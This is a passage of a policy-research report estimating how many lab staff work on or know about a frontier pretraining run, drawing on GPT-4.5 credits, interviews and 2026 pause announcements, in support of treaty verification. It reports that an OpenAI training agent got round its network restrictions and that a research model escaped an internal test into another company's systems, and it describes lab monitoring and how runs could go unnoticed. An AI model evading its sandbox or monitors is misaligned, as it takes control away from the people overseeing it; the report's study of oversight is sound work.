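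Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers are a constant share of staff. If they are right, counting all staff doesn't affect their result, which depends on how staff numbers change rather than on their level. But because the data rely on this assumption, they can't be used to count researchers. If a lab grew tenfold while its research share fell from 80% to 40%, its research staff would have grown only fivefold.

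A reasonable guess is that between a third and a little over half of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in research and engineering. There is too little evidence to make even a guess like this for the other three labs.

### Why a title does not reveal a run

OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". One person with that title might design a pretraining run while another maintains the billing system. A data firm can try to tell them apart by their skills and earlier jobs, but those don't show what each person is working on now.

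Job titles may also distort the comparison between labs. Google DeepMind uses "research scientist", one of the phrases in Schons and colleagues' keyword search. A profile that lists only "member of technical staff" and a company name provides very little information for a keyword search or a language model to use. This could explain part of the gap between Google DeepMind's 20–28% and OpenAI's 6–13%.

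Even a specific title such as "pretraining engineer" doesn't show which run someone works on, because the lab may be preparing several and people move between them without editing their profiles. Titles also don't show who knows about a run. For example, a finance manager's profile wouldn't show that they had approved the run's computing bill.

Some people also have reasons to hide what they do. Rival labs recruit heavily from one another, so a researcher tired of recruiters' messages may remove details or delete the profile. An employer worried about poaching or leaks may ask staff to keep descriptions vague. How common this is at AI labs is unknown, but People Data Labs found a possible example elsewhere. LinkedIn listed 230 people at a company called Privado, which employed about 60, and many of the profiles came from Spanish-speaking countries. *Privado* is Spanish for "private", and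 People Data Labs suspects that users typed it to conceal their employer.

Hiding of this kind would barely change a lab's estimated headcount. If all 60 members of the core run team in the invented lab of 5,000 deleted their profiles, the count would fall by 1.2%, much less than the likely error in Revelio's figure for Anthropic.

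## Who works on a single pretraining run

Public accounts by a few people who have led large training runs suggest that between a few dozen and somewhat over a hundred people work mainly on one new frontier run, and that a few hundred others contribute to it. Reproducing an older model takes far fewer people.

The fullest account of a pretraining run is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model to date (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). That April, OpenAI published *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a recorded discussion between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of its technical staff. Alex Paino specialised in pretraining data and led the machine-learning side, Amin Tootoonchian was chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data.

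### From preparation to a finished model

OpenAI began planning GPT-4.5 about two years before the discussion, when it knew a large new cluster (chips wired together to work on one job) was coming. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes with quotations from the recording, adds that the team worked for about a year before the run started. If both recollections are right, training began around spring 2024, and roughly half of the project was preparation.

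Data staff collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and choose how much of each kind to include. They also set some text aside for testing, because a model's test scores will be misleadingly high if it was trained on the test material. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on sources such as its own internal code, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Few data staff need to work on only one run, since a cleaned collection can be used for several models. But the final mixture of text is specific to each run, and the people who choose it belong to the core team.

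Meanwhile, researchers work out the model's design by training small versions of it. They fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's errors will fall as its size, data and computing power grow. These help them judge whether a change that improves a small model will also improve a large one. OpenAI also did several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5 to find problems while they were easier to fix. Researchers at this stage are mostly testing ideas for the next model. They join the core team when they start preparing one particular run.

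A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers write software that divides the work among thousands of chips, synchronizes them, and regularly saves the model's state so a crash doesn't destroy weeks of progress. For GPT-4.5, this work overlapped with the model's design. A model's shape determines how much memory and network traffic it needs, and the hardware determines which shapes run efficiently. A team member quoted by Deciphr AI said the machine-learning and systems staff began working closely together six to nine months before launch.

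The systems staff couldn't reuse the training software from GPT-4 unchanged. No single cluster had enough chips, so they had to make several clusters train one model together. Engineers who maintain a lab's general training software support every run, but those who adapt it to a new model on new hardware may spend most of a year on a single run.

Separate staff install and test the chips, replace the ones that fail and repair the network. Failures are most frequent early in a run on new hardware and then drop sharply. The staff do this work no matter which job is using the cluster, so most of them are wider contributors. Some work for other companies. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, so Microsoft employees kept some of the equipment running.

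Only a few engineers are needed to launch the job, but senior staff decide whether to launch it, because a run occupies a large part of the lab's computing power for months. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI almost always starts a run with many unresolved issues, since fixing them all first would delay it unreasonably.

Once the job is running, the core team watches it day and night. They mainly watch the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The loss should fall along a predicted curve, but it is noisy, and the team said that alarming signs turned out to be harmless about half the time. They also kept improving the software during the run, and some changes helped more than expected.

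Monitoring a training run takes experts because some faults are too obscure for someone hired only to watch a screen and restart the job. The GPT-4.5 run, for example, had several errors that looked unrelated. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the explanation with the fewest votes turned out to be correct. The cause was a bug in a routine for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a free toolkit that most of the field uses. The bug appeared only rarely, in code that most users never run. Fixing it resolved all of the errors.

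No lab has said how many people supervise a run, but the number needed for round-the-clock coverage can be estimated. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position continuously takes just over four people working 40 hours each. Staffing three positions, for specialists in the model, the software and the hardware, takes about 13. A lab could manage with fewer if engineers were on call overnight and an alarm woke them when needed.

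Evaluators test saved copies of the model during the run and the finished model afterwards. They usually test several models. Much of their work, including most safety testing, comes after post-training and so has little to do with the pretraining run.

### The people behind GPT-4.5

Altman said in the discussion that the model had taken "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort". Deciphr AI quotes this as a remark about GPT-4.5, and *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* reports that Paino also mentioned "hundreds of people" on GPT-4.5. Both sets of notes are error-prone, but they agree with each other and with the subject of the conversation. Altman's remark is often repeated as a statement about GPT-4.

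OpenAI's size also helps in interpreting Altman's remark. The company had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, so "hundreds of people" on that model would have been most of the company. By the time of GPT-4.5 it was several times larger, and hundreds of people were far from all of its staff. Altman may have meant almost all of its research effort, or he may have been speaking loosely.

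OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4.5 help to narrow down "hundreds". They contain 364 names, sorted by function.

| Group in the credits | Names |
|---|---|
| Foundational contributors | 22 |
| Research, core contributors | 31 |
| Research, other contributors | 45 |
| Scaling, core contributors | 32 |
| Scaling, other contributors | 55 |
| Safety systems | 33 |
| Deployment | 127 |
| Executive leadership | 19 |
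| Total | 364 |

The biggest group, deployment, put the model into products and had little to do with training it. Without deployment, safety and the executives, 185 names remain, and 85 of them are foundational or core contributors. That figure of 85 is the best public clue to the size of the core team for the run, although OpenAI doesn't define its categories, and some of the 85 probably worked on post-training.

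The list also covers a two-year project, and not everyone on it was there at the same time. It includes Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who left the company five months before the release. It omits Selsam, whom OpenAI chose to discuss the work in public. Selsam may have joined late or worked mostly on research for later models, but the omission shows that even a long list can leave out someone who knows a great deal about a run.

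### Team sizes at the other labs

The most useful figure comes from Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 model, who was interviewed on The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (18 December 2025). According to TeamDay's write-up of the interview, *Inside Gemini 3*, he said that "maybe 150-200 people" worked day to day on pretraining, including data, the model, infrastructure and evaluation. That is around 3% of the lab's roughly 6,000 staff.

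This figure fits the definition of a core run team better than any contributor list, because it covers people working at the same time and excludes post-training and product staff. It is probably still too high for one run, because Google makes Gemini models in several sizes and some of the pretraining staff were presumably already working on the next generation.

When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, on 30 May 2024, he managed a team of more than 40 people who trained the company's language models. If Anthropic grew steadily between the totals reported for 2023 and the end of 2024, it had about 500 employees at the time, and the team was about 8% of the company.

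The same share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026 would be more than 400 people. The number working on one run is almost certainly lower, because a company of that size has several models in progress and much of its growth was probably in sales and support. But the team has very likely grown well beyond 40. *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025) summarises an autumn 2025 interview in which Joseph said that specialists can optimise their own areas better, but that a larger team may find it harder to take bold risks or understand the whole system.

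Neither Meta nor xAI seems to have given a comparable figure. The closest for Meta is from September 2025, when its finance chief described TBD Lab as a few dozen researchers and engineers. But that unit also does work other than pretraining, and it can draw on infrastructure staff elsewhere in the company. For xAI, the only figure available is its total staff, which is uncertain.

| Lab | Date | Figure | Who it counts |
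|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | More than 40 | The head of training's whole team |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | 85 | Foundational and core contributors to GPT-4.5 |
| Meta | September 2025 | A few dozen | The unit that builds the largest models |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 150–200 | Everyone working day to day on pretraining |
| xAI | – | None | – |

The labs' pretraining groups differ less in size than their total staffs do. Google DeepMind was about twelve times Anthropic's size when each gave its number, but its pretraining group was only four or five times as large.

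### Why contributor lists are too long

Contributor lists give much higher numbers. Scher and colleagues counted 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. These lists cover a year or more of work and mix pretraining with post-training, safety, product work and management. They are rough upper bounds on the size of one run's team, though they can also omit people, as the GPT-4.5 credits did.

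A longer credits list doesn't mean a larger pretraining run. GPT-5's credits have 106 more names than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

Scher and colleagues estimated the number of researchers at top AI companies by first adding up these three lists and three shorter ones, with 199, 177 and 168 names. The total was 2,708, with 42% from Gemini 1.5. They raised it to about 5,000 to allow for companies, including Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little to be counted.

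The allowance is almost as large as the count. The six lists average 451 names. If Anthropic and xAI each had that many, the total would be about 3,600, and reaching 5,000 would take three more companies of the same size. That is plausible, because other companies also train large models, but the 5,000 is more a judgement than a measurement. Dividing it by the number of companies or models wouldn't give the size of a run's team, because the lists it is based on also include people who didn't work on the run.

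Wider definitions give bigger numbers. Scher cites estimates from thousands, for technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. A treaty that restricts research has to deal with about that many people, far more than the teams that a treaty restricting large runs has to find.

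David Luan, a former OpenAI executive who later led an AI lab at Amazon, gave a much lower figure, "sub-150", for the number of people Luan would trust with a very large computing budget. Scher and colleagues quote this figure alongside their own estimate. Luan was counting people across the industry who have the judgement to direct such work, not the team on any one run, so the figure isn't comparable to the similar one for Gemini's pretraining staff. Most people on a run don't need that judgement, because they carry out or support a plan that others have made.

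If the 150 people in Luan's estimate were spread evenly over the five labs compared here, each lab would have 30, which may be close to the number of people who lead a run. OpenAI named 22 foundational contributors to GPT-4.5. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, but both numbers suggest that no more than a few dozen people make the main technical choices in a run.

### How small a team could be

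Altman also asked the GPT-4.5 staff how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch, using everything OpenAI had since learned and built. They gave an offhand estimate of about five to ten people, but their reasons for it are sound.

Much of the work on a new model is running experiments to find out which ideas fail. A team repeating GPT-4 could skip nearly all of those experiments, because OpenAI already knows a design, a data mixture and a set of training settings that work.

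Another reason is that the software already exists. To train GPT-4.5, OpenAI built systems that could handle more chips and more failures than GPT-4's training had involved. Training the older, smaller model again would strain those systems much less. Weights & Biases also reports that retraining GPT-4 would now take far fewer people.

But that core team of five to ten people would rely on years of work by others, who cleaned the datasets, maintain the software and keep the cluster running. A group that left OpenAI with only the recipe would need many more people or much more time. Five to ten people are also too few to staff three seats around the clock, so the estimate holds only if the job rarely needs attention or people answer alarms at night.

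These savings are much smaller for a new frontier model, because a lab usually builds one to go beyond what its old recipe and software can do. OpenAI applied everything it had learned from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and still needed hundreds of people, because the larger scale brought new kinds of failure. Tootoonchian said the team was at the edge of what it could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would need systems that tolerate faults with less human effort.

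For a treaty, the smaller number may matter more, because someone breaking a limit on training doesn't have to build the best model. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the level at which their draft treaty would ban a run. A lab could break that ban by repeating an earlier run, with a team close to the size Altman's staff described.

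### What AI agents have changed

AI agents can now do much of a pretraining team's daily work. Borgeaud said in December 2025 that a lot of this work was running experiments, babysitting them and collecting the results, and expected agents to speed it up considerably over the following year. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 other researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first help people program, then work more independently and eventually make discoveries of its own.

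*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures published by the labs themselves. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, nearly six for every employee. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

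The effect differs from stage to stage:

| Stage | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Generate and filter training data | Choose the overall mixture |
| Design and tests | Propose, run and analyse experiments | Set the main direction |
| Training software | Write most of the code | Specify the work and check parts of it |
| Launch | Prepare the job | Approve an expensive run |
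| Supervision | Watch measurements and investigate alarms | Decide whether to stop, change or continue |
| Evaluation | Build tests and summarise results | Judge whether the model is good enough |

The entries for data, code, evaluation and approval draw on Pistillo and colleagues. The entries for launch and supervision are partly inference, because no lab has publicly described how it uses agents to watch a frontier pretraining run. Agents that can write and debug a lab's code can presumably also read its logs and restart a failed job, but a lab may hesitate to let them change a run that has cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

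Labs have automated decision-making less than any other part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people, such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees, still make the most consequential decisions. The researchers say companies may soon start to delegate some of these to AI, including whether to approve a costly pretraining run. Until that happens, at least a few people will know about every authorised run.

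None of this shows that teams have become smaller. A lab that can do the same work with half the people may keep all of them and try twice as many ideas, especially while racing its rivals. Anthropic's headcount grew quickly in the same months as its use of agents. It reported that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. This gives labs a reason to remove people from the process, but until they do, hiring more people could also reduce the wait.

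Automation has probably reduced the minimum number of people a run needs by more than it has reduced the number who actually work on one. The actual number matters for an ordinary commercial run, but the minimum is a better guide for a run that someone wants to hide, since its organisers would have a reason to involve as few people as possible.

### Estimates for the two groups

The core team on a new frontier model's training run probably has between 40 and 150 people. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's training team in 2024, and the credits for GPT-4.5 suggest about 85. The upper figure is the low end of Borgeaud's range for Google DeepMind, which probably includes people working on other models. Because evidence from three labs points to the same order of magnitude, this estimate could be off by a factor of two but is very unlikely to be off by a factor of ten.

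The number of wider contributors is much less certain, probably between 100 and 600. The lower end is the 100 people whom OpenAI credited for research or scaling on GPT-4.5 without listing them as core or foundational. The upper end is based on the share of GPT-4.5 names that belonged to research, scaling or the foundational group, which was about half. Half of the 1,135 names for Gemini 1.5 is nearly 600. That estimate includes the core team, which makes it too high, but the lists also leave out some of the people who maintain shared tools and clusters, which makes it too low. Neither end counts employees of cloud companies or other suppliers.

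| Type of run | Core run team | Wider contributors | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 40–150 | 100–600 | Core fairly firm, wider group weak |
| Repeat of an older model at the same lab | 5–20 | Unknown, perhaps a few dozen active at the time | Weak |

The range for repeating a training run starts from the offhand estimate for GPT-4 and allows for enough people to staff a night shift properly. No lab is known to have tested how few people it could manage with.

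The team sizes behind these ranges all date from 2024 and 2025. Since then the labs have hired thousands of people, which pushes team size up, and put tens of thousands of agents to work, which pushes it down. One current figure from someone leading a run would be more useful than any further analysis of the old ones.

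## How knowledge of a run reaches the rest of the lab

A frontier-scale pretraining run takes chips away from other researchers, appears on engineers' screens and can add hundreds of millions of dollars to the computing bill. Most employees who notice one of these effects learn only that a run exists (level 1 of the four levels of knowledge). Fewer, mostly engineers, managers, finance staff and lawyers, learn its size (level 2). Many others first hear of a model when they get to use it, after the pretraining run is over.

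The levels in this table are judgements, because labs publish very little about who can see what.

| Channel | Who learns through it | Level they usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Researchers waiting for chips; managers who allocate them | 1 for researchers, 2 for managers |
| Code and job dashboards | Engineers with access | 2, or 4 if they can copy logs |
| Data purchases | Buyers, lawyers, outside suppliers | 1 at most |
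| Budgets | Executives, finance staff | 2 |
| Safety testing | Testers, monitoring staff, reviewers | 1, sometimes 2 |
| Legal and regulatory filings | Lawyers, policy staff | 2, or 3 if the run breaks a rule |
| Use of unreleased models | Potentially most employees | 1 |
| Conversation | Anyone | 1, sometimes 2 |

### Computing time and budgets

Researchers at a lab share its chips, so a large run leaves fewer for everyone else. People whose experiments wait longer in the queue can guess that a large run is the cause. The managers who allocate the chips know how many they gave the run and for how long, so they can calculate its size.

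Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's computing went to final training runs in 2024. Press reports said OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research, a cost it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the research cost was spread over two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gave a total of $5 billion for R&D computing. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025.

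Those final runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the total. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The figures come from documents investors received in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year.

The newest comparable estimates are for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They count post-training as part of a final run, so pretraining alone would take a smaller share. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

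No newer split seems to exist for OpenAI, but the share of its R&D computing that goes to final training runs may well have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI projected that the company would spend $9 billion on R&D computing that year, and GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. As of November 2026, OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

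A run that uses 10% of a lab's computing for the year takes a larger share while it lasts, so other researchers notice it more than the annual figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, 70,000 chips cost about $3.4 million a day. OpenAI spent an average of $13.7 million a day on R&D computing that year, so the run would have taken about a quarter of it while it lasted. Across Epoch AI's ranges for chips and prices, the share could be anywhere from a tenth to a half, and even a tenth would be hard to hide from the people who allocate chips.

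Finance staff can work out a run's size from its cost, but only if someone has set a budget for the run. At $2 per chip-hour, $400 million buys 200 million chip-hours. Even at 15% of peak speed, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the chips would perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. A lab that rents a cluster by the month, however, gets one bill for everything the cluster does, and an accountant who pays it might learn nothing about any particular job.

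The investor documents of September 2024, for example, showed investors and journalists how much OpenAI spent on training. GPT-4.5 was probably still training then or had just finished, but readers could not have learned from the totals that one very large run accounted for a few hundred million dollars of the spending.

### Code, dashboards and data purchases

Engineers start a training job from code and a settings file, which normally gives the model's dimensions and the number of chips. Many computing clusters have a dashboard that lists current jobs with their owners, sizes and start times. Anyone who can open the settings file or the dashboard could reach level 2 within minutes. If they can also save the run's logs, they have evidence they could show an outsider, which is level 4.

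OpenAI has described one such system, *Control Room*, which tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the sampling that some kinds of training require. It can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Pretraining mostly consists of predicting existing text, so a pretraining run might appear there only through side jobs, such as tests of saved copies of the model. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, would be much more visible.

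People outside a run's team can also learn about a particular job through monitoring. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards.

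Data purchases reveal much less. A lawyer who negotiates a licence for a publisher's archive, or a manager who orders thousands of worked examples, knows that the lab plans to train something. They don't usually know which model will use the data, when training will start or how many chips it will take, and the supplier knows even less.

### Safety tests and legal filings

Testing brings in people who did not build the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, provides for tests during development and before release. An internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. Testers and reviewers learn that the model exists and what it can do. Testers don't need to know how many FLOP were used to train it, though the senior reviewers could presumably ask.

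Some testers now come from outside the lab. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had begun on-site assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants companies to give them access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could be useful witnesses, and their jobs don't depend directly on the lab. But they aren't on its payroll, so they belong in a separate count from K.

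Safety paperwork may soon widen the group further, because people have to write, check and approve it. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, so it would add few people who know about a pretraining run while it is happening.

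Regulatory work involves fewer people, but they are unusually well placed to learn about a run. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used each model, including to develop other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the code specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal use.

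OpenAI publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. Such a document describes procedures, so an employee who reads it learns nothing about a particular run. The lawyers and policy staff who prepare the confidential reports need more detail. Those who know both a run's size and what the lab has told regulators can recognise a breach on their own, which puts them at level 3. Few other employees are likely to see both.

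Charnock and colleagues also warn that detailed figures on how a developer divides its computing could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. An employee who saw the detailed figures could presumably draw the same conclusion.

### When employees start using the model

Awareness of a model probably grows most when a lab lets its own staff use it for everyday work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, employees use it outside those environments, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. External deployment is release to customers.

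OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters it uses for the public, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that passes the review gets access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

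So some people learn of the run through the review itself, and thousands more may learn of it after approval. Employees who try the new model know that a training run must have taken place, but they can't tell from chatting with it how many FLOP the run used. They also learn this late. If Epoch AI's dates are right, GPT-4.5 finished pretraining about five months before its release in February 2025. Staff who tried it during those months could have reported the run, but only after it was too late to help anyone stop it.

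Employees may also find out about other runs by asking a model that has access to Slack and source code. Someone could ask what is running on a cluster, and the model might find the answer in a message or a settings file. It might not find the answer if the lab restricts it to material that the person asking is allowed to see.

Labs have disclosed little about how many employees get early access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's assessment that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. The best detail so far is Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". That suggests access well beyond the training team, but "widely"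 could mean 500 people or 5,000.

Staff may also get a model before outside experts have finished testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said outside tests ended only after broad internal use began. Another said outsiders had finished testing for cyberattack skills, scheming and situational awareness before such use.

Some models may also never go beyond internal use. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected models that can do AI research to stay inside the labs, and a fifth expected a public release. If a model stayed internal, employees and embedded assessors might be the only people who ever had direct evidence of its training run.

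### Conversation

Colleagues talk about their work, and one remark can reveal anything that the other channels do. If a scheduler mentions over lunch that 60,000 chips are busy until August, everyone at the table reaches level 2. Field and colleagues' interviewees also described a culture of boasting about what models can do, and thought that insiders leaking milestones would make models harder to keep secret.

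Company meetings spread news faster, and sometimes well beyond the company. At an all-hands meeting, Sam Altman discussed possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, and his remarks were in the press by 11 September 2026 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A chief executive presumably expects remarks to the whole company to get out, so the case shows more about how news travels than about how well staff keep a real secret.

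### How a large run can pass unnoticed

In a lab where 90% of R&D computing goes to other work, a big job is not unusual. Researchers make large trial runs before a final run, and the two may look the same on a dashboard for the first few weeks. Labs also run big jobs that don't train a model, as when OpenAI described using 10,000 AI agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. So an employee who sees thousands of busy chips has no particular reason to suspect an undeclared model.

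If a job is labeled with a code name or the name of an old project, only people who know what the name means will connect it with a new model. When a run uses several clusters, as GPT-4.5's did, a technician at one site sees only part of it and may underestimate its total size.

Most employees also have little reason to look, because news that the lab is training another model is routine. People tend to remember that a run is happening but not how many chips it uses, which leaves them at level 1.

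A small run is much easier to overlook among a lab's other work than a large one. A run that reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed, which cost around $1.1 million at $2 an hour. At 15% of peak speed, it would cost $3.7 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.1 million on R&D computing about every two hours, and $3.7 million about every seven. A thousand H100s at half of peak speed would finish the run in a little over three weeks.

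A run of that size would not cause a shortage of chips, so other researchers wouldn't notice the missing capacity. It would not need its own line in the budget either, so finance staff might never see it. The only people who would know about it are those who work on it, anyone who reads its code or looks closely at the dashboard, and whoever they tell. GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence of how visible a run just over the limit would be, even though the same treaty would ban both.

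### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays, which show how openly the labs treat their largest runs under normal conditions.

The first came on 18 August, when OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also named an upcoming model, Astra. Heath (2026) covered the news in TIME the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anyone who followed the news now knew that OpenAI was preparing a record run, but not how large it would be.

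The second pause followed the incident of 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while staff looked for the cause and added two further barriers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) shows that the pause was public by 27 September, while it was still under way. The pause must have directly affected many research staff, who would have wanted to know why their work had stopped.

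On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day.

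The delay also gives a rough minimum for how many employees knew about the run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of models to projects such as alignment. That is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, and most of them presumably heard the reason. Since pretraining was due to start in November, the people preparing it probably learned of the change days or weeks before the public did. After the essay, every employee could know that a run was planned for January, but only at level 1, because Amodei didn't give its size.

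These announcements are good evidence that the existence of a large run is not normally a secret inside a lab, or even outside it. But they are weak evidence about a run that a lab's leaders want to hide, because leaders chose to publish all three, and a company that was breaking a treaty would not. A pause also attracts more attention than a run, because people ask questions when their own work stops.

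### Press reports of unreleased models

Leaks are a better test because the company did not choose to release the information. *Anonymous Sources*, compiled by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which unnamed insiders raised safety-related concerns about AI companies. Three involve a model before its release. A fourth case, from summer 2026, came to light through an accident.

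| Public by | Model | How the news got out | Time from training to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, including one who had tested o3, told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety tests from months to days | Unknown; about four months after OpenAI previewed the model |
| 15 May 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Engineers described an unready model, and The Wall Street Journal reported it | Unknown; about six weeks after Meta previewed the model, which was then still training |
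| February 2026 | A version of xAI's Grok | Current and former staff said that Elon Musk had delayed it because it knew too little about the video game Baldur's Gate | Unknown |
| 18 August 2026 | An OpenAI research model | The model broke out of an internal test in July and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face | Unknown; about six weeks after the security response began |

In the first three cases, the public already knew about the model or its product line, and insiders added that it was late, weak or poorly tested. The public didn't know about the fourth model, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's named models. OpenAI had no plans to release it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident on 5 July. If the model had stayed inside its test environment, the public might never have heard of it. So a lab can build a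 model as large as one of its products without the public noticing, though many OpenAI staff may have known about this one.

None of AIWI's 16 cases revealed a secret pretraining run. Labs may have hidden such runs well, or there may have been none to reveal. Employees who knew of one may also have seen no reason to speak, since no treaty banned large runs and most insiders in the collection wanted to expose something they thought was wrong. A ban would give such employees a stronger reason to speak.

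The sample can't show which explanation is right, because it includes only runs that someone disclosed. If four unreleased models were reported, the table would be the same whether there were four such models in total or forty. The delays in the table also don't show how long a secret usually lasts, because they exclude secrets that are still being kept.

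## How labs limit who knows about a project

AI labs restrict access to internal information mainly to stop rivals and foreign governments from stealing it. The measures they have made public protect finished models and the methods behind them. No public account describes any of the five developers hiding a large pretraining run from most of its staff. The closest case is OpenAI's o1, which employees in 2024 could discuss only with colleagues cleared for the project.

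### Weights, methods and existence

A model's weights are the values its parameters have after training. Anyone who steals them gets the finished model without paying to train it. But the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, so a lab can keep them on a few closely watched machines and look for unusually large transfers.

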